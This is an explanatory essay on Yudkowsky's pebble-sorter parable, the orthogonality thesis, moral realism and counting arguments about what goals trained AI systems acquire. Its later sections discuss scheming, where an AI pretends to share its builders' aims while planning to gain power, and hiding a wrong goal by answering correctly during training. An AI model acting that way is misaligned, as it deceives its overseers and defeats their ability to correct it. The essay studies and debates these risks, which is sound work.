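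The realist can add that imagining a clever paperclip-maker does not prove that one could exist. The pebble-sorters' children might easily imagine a hero from a story who builds the largest correct heap of all. But no such heap could exist, because there is no largest prime number, and anyone who does not know the proof would not see the contradiction. The idea of a superintelligence devoted to paperclips might contain a similar contradiction that is just as hard to spot.

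This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the pebble story as a proof. The story makes a machine with an alien goal easy to imagine, which helps readers who had assumed that the idea made no sense, but it does not rule out a hidden contradiction. A realist who claims that there is one needs to say what it is, and the comparison with mathematics supplies only part of the answer. A mind that discovers that 1957 is not prime has learned something about numbers but has not yet acquired a desire, and a mind that discovers a moral truth might not acquire one either.

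Häggström argues that this objection succeeds only if three things are true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that has learned it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it. The objection does threaten the possibility claim, because he concedes that if all three hold, most of his own reasoning about paperclip maximizers fails, and such a machine would give up its goal once it became intelligent enough.

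The requirement that knowledge lead to action is the hardest to defend. *Internalism* is the view that moral judgement motivates by its nature. In its strong form, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45 per cent for the opposing view. He adds that realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism, so multiplying the percentages would not give the share who hold both views. Many internalists hold weaker versions, in which moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other motives can outweigh the moral one. Either exception could easily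 apply to a paperclip maximizer.

Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism would not help. He considers the *amoralist*, a person who understands moral theory very well and gives other people good moral advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that somebody could behave like this. They say that such a person uses moral words without fully meaning them, and so is not sincerely judging that anything is wrong. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and its truth would not make anybody act morally. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist could conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

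A realist might answer that an amoralist has failed to understand something, and that a superintelligence would understand it. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp how bad agony is without being moved to prevent it. But the machine might not need this kind of understanding to get its way. It could know exactly how people behave in pain, what they will give up to avoid it and which threats work best on them, and that would be enough for planning.

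Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher and realist, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. He would accept great suffering next Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on Wednesday, though he knows that he will mind when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, and most readers agree. Yet the man makes no mistake in logic or prediction, and he could be very skilled at scheduling his pain for Tuesdays. If a goal can be irrational without impairing the reasoning used to pursue it, a realist may be right to call the paperclip maximizer irrational and still have no reason to think it impossible or harmless.

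Even the full Tall Order might not protect humanity. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which agents should produce as much pleasure as they can. A superintelligence that followed it would have reason to convert matter into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure for its mass, and human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement. Müller and Cannon also see some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, although they do not endorse the idea. Dung thinks that if extinction really were morally best, we probably ought not to resist it, but most people would first want to be very sure of the moral theory.

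### Might learning bring morality with it?

According to Dung, anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis must show that a mind needs particular final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton comes closer to this than the other critics do. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he asks how artificial systems might become sensitive to ethical concerns, by which he means, roughly, able to reliably detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton considers whether this capacity has a "root connection" with the capacity to respond properly to evidence. If it does, a highly intelligent machine might have ethical sensitivity built in so deeply that nobody could easily remove it without seriously impairing the machine's ability to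 solve problems.

Railton takes this possibility seriously because of how he thinks learning works. In his abstract *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, he proposes studying moral thought as one case of thought in general, rather than asking only whether evolution has given people special moral dispositions. He cites evidence that foraging animals use general-purpose learning to build models of their surroundings and of the actions open to them. These models include expectations about both what will happen and how good or bad it will be. An animal that learned only facts, with no sense of which outcomes were better, would not know where to forage. Valuing is therefore part of intelligent behaviour from the beginning. Dung reports that Railton also draws on evidence about psychopaths, whose cognitive deficits suggest that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other.

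The claim about foraging is plausible, but the values in an animal's model are its own. A squirrel judges which trees are worth visiting by what they offer to squirrels. To get from there to ethics, one would have to show that a capable learner also comes to value things from the point of view of others. A machine that dealt with people would be handicapped if it couldn't detect what matters to them. But a swindler needs to notice that his victim is lonely just as much as a friend does, and they differ in what they do about it. Railton's definition includes responding appropriately as well as detecting, and the evidence for a general link with intelligence seems much stronger for detecting.

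Human evidence cannot easily settle the question, because people have social feelings the whole time they are learning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, and Dung cites this as a reason to think that intelligence helps people see moral truths. But those scientists had grown up with parents and friends, and the Nazis persecuted a number of them.

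As Dung reads him, Railton appears to argue that superintelligent systems would *by default* acquire moral abilities in the course of acquiring their other abilities, not that every possible way of building one would make it moral. His hypothesis could therefore be correct even if a paperclip maximizer is possible. It bears on the likelihood claim, because if Railton is right, a machine with monstrous goals would be an unusual product of the methods people actually use, and there would be less reason to worry about one. The hypothesis would also be more hopeful for engineers than anything that follows from moral realism, because they might be able to test it by checking whether systems trained to be more capable also become more considerate.

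### Would a strange goal last?

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* raises a different difficulty, about what happens to goals over time. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist somewhere among all possible minds, that an AI could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, and that no argument would persuade every mind. But it disputes the expectation that a machine would stay devoted to a trivial goal, picked up by accident in training, while it repeatedly improved itself and competed with others.

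The argument begins with the effort needed to keep such a goal. "Paperclip" is a rough human category, so as a machine's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what the category corresponds to. A pebble-sorting AI would have a similar problem. It could handle prime numbers easily, but it would have to decide whether a cracked pebble was one pebble or two, and at what size a pebble became a boulder. The essayist thinks that a rival that valued intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake would avoid much of this work and tend to win in the long run. The surviving machines would then be those that wanted more intelligence above all, a conclusion the essayist draws from the philosopher Nick Land.

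The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximizer could also pursue intelligence, as a means to more paperclips. The essayist grants this, but rightly thinks it leaves open which kind of motivation would hold up better under reflection and unforeseen changes. Still, a machine able to run a planet might need very little effort to keep track of paperclips, and "intelligence" is hardly an easier category to track. Researchers have produced dozens of definitions of it, and a machine devoted to increasing its own intelligence would have to keep deciding what counted as an increase.

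The essayist's best evidence comes from human beings. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants have used it to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Simple drives seem to broaden as minds become more capable. But people still enjoy sugar and flirting, as the essayist admits, and no human has had the power of Biko's machine to inspect its own goals and protect them from change. Human history may be better evidence about minds with many untidy desires than about a mind with one.

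Competition also works only while there are competitors, and a machine with a stupid goal might gain enough of an advantage to suppress every rival and keep the goal for good. The essayist calls this "the real crux", and replies that holding on to that much power would be extremely demanding, since the machine would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for dangers it could not foresee. No doubt it would, but the machine could still be doing all that thinking to make more paperclips. A commenter instead questioned whether the more intelligent machines would win, pointing out that ants are enormously successful without being clever. If small programs could copy themselves quickly and with few resources, vast numbers of them might outcompete a few very intelligent machines. Another participant answered that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that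 we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

The essayist lists several findings that would count against the argument. For example, increasingly capable systems might keep exactly the targets they were trained on even as their understanding of the world changed greatly, or agents with narrow goals might regularly beat agents that cultivated intelligence. These possibilities have to be tested by experiment, and the pebble story provides no evidence about them.

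People who worry about AI might accept the essayist's forecast and still worry. The winners of this competition would want ever more intelligence and might not care at all whether humans survive. Most humans would reject that goal as firmly as they would reject making paperclips. The forecast therefore does little to weaken the likelihood claim, but it does count against a stronger prediction that superintelligent machines will have trivial goals and keep them.

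Häggström, crediting Stuart Armstrong with the idea, pictures all possible final goals as points in a space, and a machine's goal as moving through that space as the machine reflects and improves. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could come to rest at nearly any point. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it could rest only at the goal that morality prescribes. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, each attracting the machines whose goals started near it. Designers could not then give a lasting superintelligence whatever goal they liked, but they would still have some choice. They would need to find out which resting places were good for humanity and start the machine close enough to one of them.

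## Are human values as arbitrary as the pebble-sorters' heaps?

Most readers find the pebble-sorters' passion pointless, and the sorters would think the same about music. Yudkowsky wrote the story to support the view that it is simply true that caring about people is better than sorting pebbles. He thinks a sorter who understood what humans mean by "better" would agree, although no argument could make the sorter care about people. He therefore rejects the conclusion, easy to draw from the story, that human values are just as arbitrary as the sorters' and matter to us only because we happen to have them.

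### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky's view depends on treating "right" as the name of a fixed standard, as "prime" is. Twelve days before he posted the pebble story, he explained this in *The Meaning of Right* by comparing "right" with "sexy". Whether somebody is sexy seems to depend on who is looking, so "sexy" could stand for a function with two inputs, an admirer and a person to admire. But if we fix one admirer's taste, the function needs only the person to admire.

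Yudkowsky uses "right" with a fixed meaning. When he calls an action right, he means that it does well on a long list of considerations, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and whether justice has been served. He does not mean that the person doing it approves of it, or that he himself will approve of it next year. Nobody could write down the whole list. It also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them, so his present opinions only approximate it.

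He illustrates the difference by imagining that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If "right" meant whatever the speaker approves of, he would be correct to call killing right once the pill took effect. On his account, killing is still wrong, and he has merely stopped acting on what is right.

He also imagines people, perhaps unable to count, whose brains automatically register the remainder when a number of objects is divided by 5. Seventeen objects would strike them as having something in common with two objects, because 17 leaves a remainder of 2. They would be wrong to think of the remainder as an extra physical ingredient, like an electric charge, but 17 objects would still leave a remainder of 2. The pebble-sorters are in much the same position with primes. Answering Luke Muehlhauser in a later discussion, Yudkowsky said that the moral awfulness of a murder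 is exactly as intrinsic to it as primeness is to a heap of pebbles. Primeness is not a physical part of a heap of five, but nobody could make the heap composite without changing the number of pebbles.

The philosopher G. E. Moore challenged accounts like this one by pointing out that, whatever property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", people can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Yudkowsky replies that the question feels open only because nobody can spell out the standard. If we could, "Why is happiness good?" would become something like "Why does 4 = 4?", since happiness is part of the standard. This would explain the feeling, but the question would also feel open if "good" meant something else entirely, so the feeling is not evidence for either side.

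Four days after the pebble story, Yudkowsky applied the account to the sorters by putting a "p-" in front of their moral words. A sorter p-should split a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19, and a galaxy full of happy people but without sorted pebbles would be p-arbitrary. Humans can accept both statements, and sorters can accept that murder is wrong, because the two species are not contradicting each other. He makes the same point about natural selection. It favours whatever spreads genes, however cruel, but that is not a disagreement with humans about what is good.

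He concluded that humans are better than the pebble-sorters because humans care about sentient lives, and he insisted that he was not being sarcastic. He wrote that he chose the human point of view "not because it is the human one, but because it is right."

### Relativism in disguise?

Many of Yudkowsky's readers did not accept this. A commenter called Roko objected that the argument stays the same if one swaps human values for the sorters' values throughout, which he considered enough to make it moral relativism. Another reader made the swap in one of Yudkowsky's own sentences. Yudkowsky had written that it is luck, "a moral miracle", that humans are built to do good, and that this luck is not what justifies their preferring fun to pebbles. The reader added "p-" to each moral word, so that the sorters did p-good by a "p-moral miracle", and this luck was not what p-justified their preferring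 pebbles to fun.

The joke shows that any creature with a coherent standard could make Yudkowsky's speech, so the speech gives no reason to think the human standard is better. The joke does not expose a contradiction, because Yudkowsky had already said that the sorters are p-better than we are.

Yudkowsky thought his critics were the relativists. He used "right" as a constant, while they used it as a variable whose value depends on the speaker. A commenter called Nominull argued that if Yudkowsky is a moral relativist because a sorter might care about primes instead of morality, then he must also be a relativist about primes, because a human might care about morality instead. But whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on whether the sorters care about primes.

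A less sympathetic commenter drew a comparison with Einstein. Suppose five years have passed on Earth since a spaceship left, but only one on board. We could decide that "year" means a year on Earth, and tell the crew that they have measured an "s-year". Time would then no longer be relative, but only because we had changed how we talk.

The commenter is right that defining a word cannot settle a question about the world. But the clocks on Earth and on the ship measure the same kind of thing, and physicists have a formula for converting one reading into the other, whereas no formula converts primeness into goodness. The sorters are measuring something else, not rightness from a different vantage point, so it seems fair to give it a different name.

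Another commenter, komponisto, asked what such a morality would be for. He thought the whole point of morality was to arbitrate between groups with different interests, such as humans and pebble-sorters, and that otherwise whoever had the bigger guns would win. Yudkowsky had already conceded most of this. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says he cannot give readers the moral arguments some of them hoped for, ones that would persuade every possible mind. He calls a clash between creatures with different goals a game or a problem, not a disagreement.

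The loss is smaller than komponisto feared, because creatures can often bargain without agreeing about what is right. In the same discussion, the commenter wedrifid pointed out that a machine devoted to paperclips and one devoted to staples might do better by jointly building an AI that served both aims than by blocking each other. The sorters might leave the Earth alone in return for a few moons full of gravel. But the terms of a bargain depend on how much each side could damage the other, so a bargain would not protect humans from sorters who had nothing to fear from them.

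People want at least two things from an objective morality: that its truths stay the same when opinions change, and that they have authority over everyone who can reason. Yudkowsky offers only the first, so he differs from a relativist who thinks a society's approval of slavery would make slavery right for that society, but realists who care about authority find his claim to objectivity hollow. According to LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky worried that the series had failed to convey his central point, and he later approached the problem from a different angle.

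In the discussion of these posts, the philosopher Richard Chappell defended the missing authority. He proposed that there are basic, unanalysable facts about what is reasonable, and that moral norms follow from them. He would not call a pencil-maximizing machine intelligent, however skilful it was, because it would fail to respond to these facts. Another participant had asked whether Chappell had any reason to prefer this account of reasonableness other than that it was his own or his culture's.

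Chappell answered that everyone's justifications have to stop somewhere, and gave the example of someone who expects the opposite of what experience suggests. Each sunrise might make him surer that the sun will not rise tomorrow. His beliefs can be consistent, and nobody can argue him out of them, because he takes each failed prediction as a sign that the next one will succeed. Most of us would still call him unreasonable. If our inability to persuade him does not make his reasoning as good as ours, perhaps our inability to persuade the sorters does not make their values as good as ours either.

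This is probably the best argument against Yudkowsky in the exchange, but the two cases differ in a way that helps him. The person who reasons backwards will keep mispredicting the sunrise, and anyone can see the errors. A sorter's heaps come out as planned, so we have no sign that anything has gone wrong with the sorter apart from our dislike of the result.

### Do people share one hidden standard?

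The sorters all follow one rule without knowing it. A commenter under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* objected that humans may have no such rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with an ancient argument from disagreement, in which the sceptic Sextus Empiricus observes that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concludes that nothing is good or bad by nature.

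Disagreement alone cannot show that human values are arbitrary, since the sorters fought a war over a question that had a right answer. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) separated several versions of the argument from disagreement. He found that some clearly fail, and that others pose a challenge but give no reason to think realists cannot meet it.

Yudkowsky expects most human disputes to resemble the one over 1957. His example is Bob, who thinks that abortion is wrong. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, or he may have based his idea of a person on a confusion about consciousness. He may have rejected his religious upbringing while it still sways his judgement without his noticing. In each case Bob could be wrong by his own standard, and his opponent Sally could help him see it. Yudkowsky is optimistic mainly because people have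 very similar brains. If three people find a pie, the thought of giving each a third will occur to all of them.

He warns against concluding too quickly that an opponent simply has different values. He would say that a paperclip maximizer does, but he would not say so even of every psychopath. A psychopath who would choose to take a cure if fully informed still shares a standard with the rest of us.

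The outcome is much harder to predict when people have all the facts and still disagree. Another commenter under the story pointed out that some people see a pig as a machine for turning corn into meat, while others see it as the moral equal of a human, and could not see how either side could convince the other even in principle. In the story, a heap of 19 pebbles beside a heap of 103 ended a war at once. Nobody has found a comparable demonstration for pigs, although people once held slaves with an easy conscience and very few now defend slavery.

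If human standards differ fundamentally, then on Yudkowsky's account two people who argue about pigs could each mean a different standard by "right", and they would no more be disagreeing than humans and sorters are. One commenter, who thought his own standard was far from identical to Yudkowsky's, suggested that Yudkowsky write "E-right" instead. Such differences would not establish Sextus's conclusion, because each standard could still have definite answers. But they would bring Yudkowsky very close to the relativism about humans that he wants to avoid. Whether he avoids it depends on whether human psychology gives people a shared standard, which his theory cannot guarantee.

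### Reasons, and where they stop

A commenter called the sorters a straw man because they never try to say why heaps matter, whereas people who work seriously on ethics do try to give reasons. The commenter later wrote that reading further in the series had cleared up this confusion.

The sorters argue with one another, and "But… 13!" is a good reason to scatter a heap of 91. But they have no reason for caring about correct heaps at all, and it is not obvious that humans do better at the same point. Yudkowsky imagines someone asking why they should press a button. The answer is that it pulls a string, which flips a switch, which stops a train, which saves a child on the tracks. If asked why the child should live, some people say that the child may grow up to be a scientist. This raises the question of why we should want scientists, and eventually there are no more answers to give.

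Another critic thought that rational sorters would notice they had no further reason for sorting and would give up, as a person may collect stamps for years and then decide it was a waste of time. But the stamps come to seem pointless by comparison with the collector's other interests, such as friends or fresh air. The sorters, who eat only in order to sort, have nothing to compare their heaps with. Running out of reasons would not stop them, just as most parents who cannot say why their child should live still care about the child.

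Humans can check one value against another, so our ethics does contain much more reasoning than the sorters'. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who feels disgust at interracial marriage can notice that it harms nobody and come to distrust the disgust. This makes human values less arbitrary in one sense, because they have had to hold up when we check them against each other. But it doesn't give a creature with none of these values a reason to adopt them.

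### Valuing those who value

Human values also differ from the sorters' because they include caring about humans. The sorters care about heaps, and would gladly die to have an AI sort the galaxy. One reader of the story thought that if each species built an AI to carry out its values, only the human one would try to preserve its makers.

A heap of seven pebbles gains nothing from being prime, but a person in pain minds the pain, whatever anyone else thinks. Human morality therefore includes a concern for how things go from other points of view, which pebble-sorting lacks and which could extend to the sorters. The commenter Yosarian2 thought that humans exploring space would not think it right to destroy or reprogram the sorters, although the sorters might p-rightly reprogram humans to sort pebbles. The two moralities are therefore symmetrical only in their logical form, and the critics who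 swapped the words did not notice how different the resulting societies would be as neighbours.

Some people have hoped to go further and show that anyone who values anything must value those who do the valuing. The February 2026 post *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?* makes a rough argument for this. It starts from a question that goes back to Plato, whether a thing is good because God wills it or God wills it because it is good. The author answers that wanting comes before goodness, since a knife is good only if we want a knife, and a good life is just the one we want. The author therefore claims that the wanting itself matters most to us and that all our other values can change. The author then doubts that a sentient creature could hold any other value fixed, as the sorters seem to do with heaps, and asks what would make such a value good.

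The post received a score of −3, and the one substantial reply said it was too confused to engage with easily. The argument deserved a fuller answer. Even if a knife is good only because I want one, it doesn't follow that I also want to be someone who wants things. The sorters could grant that heaps matter to them only because they care about heaps, and still see their capacity to care as a useful tool for sorting pebbles. Their history also shows that opinions can change a great deal while the underlying value stays the same, as happened with the heap of 91 pebbles. The author also has to accept that sentient creatures can have at least one fixed final value, the valuing of valuing, and does not explain why it must be the only one.

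The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended a similar but much more careful argument. She holds that people who act for reasons must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to reflect and to set ends, and that they must then value it in others too. It would be remarkable if this argument worked on the sorters. They could reply, as before, that they value their capacity to reflect for the sake of the heaps, and Korsgaard would have to show that this reply is incoherent and not merely chilling.

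### Older tales of strange desires

Philosophers were inventing people with odd desires long before 2008. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought desires can't be true or false, so a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a mistaken belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. By this test, Biko's followers were wrong about 91, but the sorters' love of correct heaps isn't unreasonable.

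In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a man who enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass in places such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls suggested that we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic fear of company. But if this really is the man's nature, then counting grass is what is good for him. Rawls kept the question of what makes a life good for the person living it separate from the principles of justice that everyone must obey. So the grass-counter could be a law-abiding neighbour, but the sorters recognise no principle above the heaps, which is why they went to war.

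Parfit argued against Hume using the example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, a preference that seems irrational although it rests on no false belief. Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper about what she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", and Chappell replied in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street points out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. Chappell thinks that such changes complicate the example. They may also explain some of our sense that the man is irrational, because one part of his life suffers from the indifference of another. The sorters are a cleaner case, since no sorter ever regrets having cared about heaps.

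Street's wider view resembles Yudkowsky's, but she draws a different conclusion from evolution. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) illustrates her argument with a pill that makes you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn that the pill is the only reason you believe this, the belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. Street argues that natural selection did something similar to our values. Knowing moral truths that hold independently of our attitudes would not, as far as we can tell, have helped our ancestors to reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched those truths. She concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes, and that a species with a different evolutionary history would have different moral facts.

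Yudkowsky thinks the same moral facts would apply to such a species, but it would not care about them. If a sorter tortured a child to complete a heap, he would say that the sorter had done something wrong, whereas on Street's view it may have had no reason to refrain. Both Yudkowsky and Street would want to stop it. He avoids the coincidence because he thinks evolution made us care about certain things, which we call "right", rather than giving us beliefs about a standard that existed independently of us. If a pill made you love baobab trees, it would not give you an unjustified belief, as it could if it made you believe something about where they grow.

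Yudkowsky can still use evolution to criticise particular values. Dale and Saad list several philosophers who have done so, for example by arguing that evolution undermines our wish for retribution or our preference for our own species. On Yudkowsky's account, these arguments would succeed if they would persuade people who fully understood them.

The pebble-sorters differ from these earlier characters because they have a standard that they can misapply, and over their history they make mistakes, discover them and improve. Hume's man and Rawls's grass-counter have preferences but nothing to find out about them, and Parfit's man needs only to know the date. Readers can check the sorters' results with a little arithmetic. This lets Yudkowsky show that a value can look arbitrary from outside while the people who hold it are still right or wrong about what it requires.

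But he also made his argument easier by choosing pebbles. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use the words "good" and "right" just as we do, to praise and blame one another and to decide what to do. However, one kind of moral theory describes the standard behind our use of the words, and a rival theory describes the standard behind theirs. If "right" just named the standard each people follows, the two peoples would mean different things by it and would not really be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think they would plainly be disagreeing about what is right.

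Yudkowsky's claim that humans and sorters do not disagree is easy to accept because heaps have so little to do with what we call morality. Adding "p-" to the sorters' words when translating them already assumes that they mean something different from ours. Suppose some aliens kept their promises, punished cheats and felt guilty when they lied, but gave no weight to suffering. If they told us that we ought to ignore a screaming child to keep an appointment, most people would want to say that the aliens were wrong, not just that they were using a different word.

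## Does the 2025 retelling show that machines will probably want the wrong things?

In 2025, Yudkowsky again wrote about a species with a passion for prime numbers. In chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares tell a parable about intelligent, birdlike aliens who evolved to feel strongly that a nest is "correct" only if it holds a prime number of stones. *Orthogonality*, a page of the book's online companion, continues the story with a conversation between two of the birds. The boy-bird hopes the girl-bird doesn't think nests are just arbitrary. She doesn't, and she thinks birds are born to ask which nests are correct, and that the true answer is that thirteen stones are correct and nine are not. In her view, aliens who care about something else are not disagreeing with her about thirteen. Yudkowsky thinks about what is right in much the same way.

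The book uses its parable to make a stronger claim than the pebble story did. The sorters were certain that a clever machine would build correct heaps, and their story showed only that it could have a strange goal instead. Yudkowsky and Soares make the likelihood claim, that a clever machine probably will have a strange goal. Straight after the parable, they say that most alien species would probably not want a large prime number of stones in every home, and that this is "an easy call", like predicting that your next lottery ticket will lose. They similarly predict that most powerful AIs, if people build them by anything like current methods, would not choose "a future full of happy, free people".

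The prediction about aliens is easy because nothing connects them to the birds. If two species evolved on different planets, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to care about prime numbers of stones. AI companies, however, train their machines on vast amounts of human writing. The birds would be in a similar position if they trained a machine on everything birds had ever written, including their many discussions of nests, and rewarded it whenever it approved of thirteen stones. The machine might still end up caring about something else, but that prediction would no longer be as safe as predicting that a lottery ticket will lose.

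### Counting possible goals

Critics call the lottery comparison a counting argument, meaning an inference from "most possible goals are bad for us" to "the goal a machine ends up with will probably be bad for us". Its premises are that a machine will end up with one of an enormous range of possible goals, that only a tiny share of those goals would leave humans alive and well, and that the way people build the machine does not strongly favour that share.

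Suppose a machine could have any one of 1,000 goals, and humans could live with only one of them. If its builders pick a goal at random, the chance of a good result is 1 in 1,000. If they instead train the machine in a way that makes the good goal 999 times as likely as any particular bad one, the chance rises to 1 in 2. If training makes the good goal about 99,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is 99 in 100. There are 999 bad goals in every case, so whether the machine will probably want the wrong things depends on how its builders choose the goal. Training could also make a good result less likely than a random choice would, for instance by rewarding the machine for flattery.

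Some readers of the book made this objection soon after it came out. One granted that a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but pointed out that this does not show AI companies will miss. The number of bad goals still matters, because it determines how strongly training must favour the good one. If only one goal in a trillion were acceptable, a process that made it a million times as likely as each of the others would still almost always fail.

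Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the book's reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate the odds against a working protein assembling by chance and conclude that evolution is impossible. They leave out natural selection, which keeps whatever works and builds on it. Gyges says the creationist argument is like claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. AI companies likewise modify systems they already have and train them mostly on data that humans produced, rather than drawing from the space of all possible minds.

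Gyges also accuses Yudkowsky of a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim and then defending only a modest one when challenged. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly complains that people move from the claim that hostile AI is possible to the claim that alignment is extremely unlikely. In the passage about lottery tickets, though, Yudkowsky and Soares make the bold claim openly.

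As further evidence, Gyges cites the book's statement that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges thinks this makes sense only if Yudkowsky and Soares imagine something like a random draw. That doesn't seem to follow, since an engineer can be almost certain that a bridge will fall without imagining that its builders chose the design at random. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI companies have very little control over what their machines come to want. If they are right about that, they could be right about the outcome, but they need to argue for it separately.

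### What counts as a random goal?

Anyone who treats a goal as a random draw also has to say how the draw is made. The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The puzzle is to find the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle. If you pick two random points on the circle and join them, the chance is 1 in 3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, it is 1 in 2. If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line, it is 1 in 4. Each method sounds like choosing a line at random, and nothing in the question favours one of them.

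There are likewise many ways to choose a goal at random. The post's author concludes that counting can give us reason to be uncertain about what a machine will want, but not to be confident that it will kill us. A commenter replied that the choice of method hardly matters, because almost any way of assigning probabilities to possible minds would give friendly ones a tiny share unless we deliberately built in a lot of specific information about friendliness. This is a good reply, since the three answers to Bertrand's puzzle differ by a factor of two at most, and it would take much more than that to make friendly machines likely.

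But AI companies do build in a lot of specific information. The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, the author supposes that the great majority would produce one with no legs, and many would produce little more than a blob of brain. Anyone who counted these creatures would expect clever animals to be legless, but legs are common because natural selection favours them. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it would be to devise a process that favours "don't kill us" as reliably as natural selection favours legs.

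The commenter accepted that we should rely mostly on knowledge of the process, but still thought that counting gave us a starting point. A growing mole with blurred edges is more worrying than one without those features, even though only a test can show whether it is cancer. The author agreed, but the two still disagreed about how worried to be before the test.

### Learning to add

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) compares the count with what training produces for one kind of bad outcome, scheming, in which an AI pretends to share our aims while planning to gain power. It criticizes an argument by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, who suggested that almost any long-term goal could give a machine a reason to scheme, whereas an honest machine needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers,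 so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions, and in the experiment they cite, researchers trained the network on only 992. A rule that got all of those right could give any answers to the rest. The number of such rules has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those rules would be useless for addition. Such networks do learn to answer questions they have not seen, although counting the rules would lead us to expect the network to memorize its 992 answers and fail on everything else.

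Tom Goldstein and colleagues made such useless networks by deliberately training them to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. The networks scored nearly perfectly in training but did no better than guessing on new examples. They were often quite similar internally to the good networks that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training could have led to bad networks too, but it consistently produced good ones.

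Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their example about addition can't support so low a figure, because discrediting one argument for scheming doesn't rule scheming out. Their other reasons include evidence that networks learn behaviour that changes gradually more easily than behaviour that switches suddenly, as a schemer's must when it stops pretending. But so low an estimate for systems that nobody has built yet still requires a lot of confidence.

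Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that counting still works if we count the possible settings of a network's internal numbers instead of the rules it could learn. Many different settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour can generally arise from more settings than complicated behaviour can. We should therefore expect a network to learn addition, because the rule for addition is far simpler than a list of arbitrary answers. This explains the addition example, but to predict a machine's goals in the same way, we would need to know which goals are simple for a network, and no one has a good way of measuring that.

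Steven Byrnes, also commenting on the essay, argued that simplicity would not favour the goal we want. A program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in the computer's memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, so simple machines might have arbitrary goals. He also argued that learning goals differs from learning addition. A network that has learned the wrong rule for adding will get sums wrong, and training can correct it. A very clever machine with the wrong goal could work out that it should give the right answers for now, which would leave training with no mistakes to correct.

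This reply is the most serious one, but it works only for machines that can already plan such a deception. Byrnes accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if this kind of strategic pretence is unrealistic for other reasons. An optimist could grant that such machines may come and still expect training to give them decent goals before they are clever enough to hide bad ones.

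### Many ways to pass a test

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument than the one about lottery tickets. On another page of the book's companion, they explain why training may not give an AI the goal its builders intended. They imagine training an AI to paint your barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or it might instead like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks from you. Most likely it would have a mixture of such preferences. All of them would lead it to paint the barn, so you could not tell from tests which ones it had. The difference would show only later, when the AI was cleverer or had other things to do.

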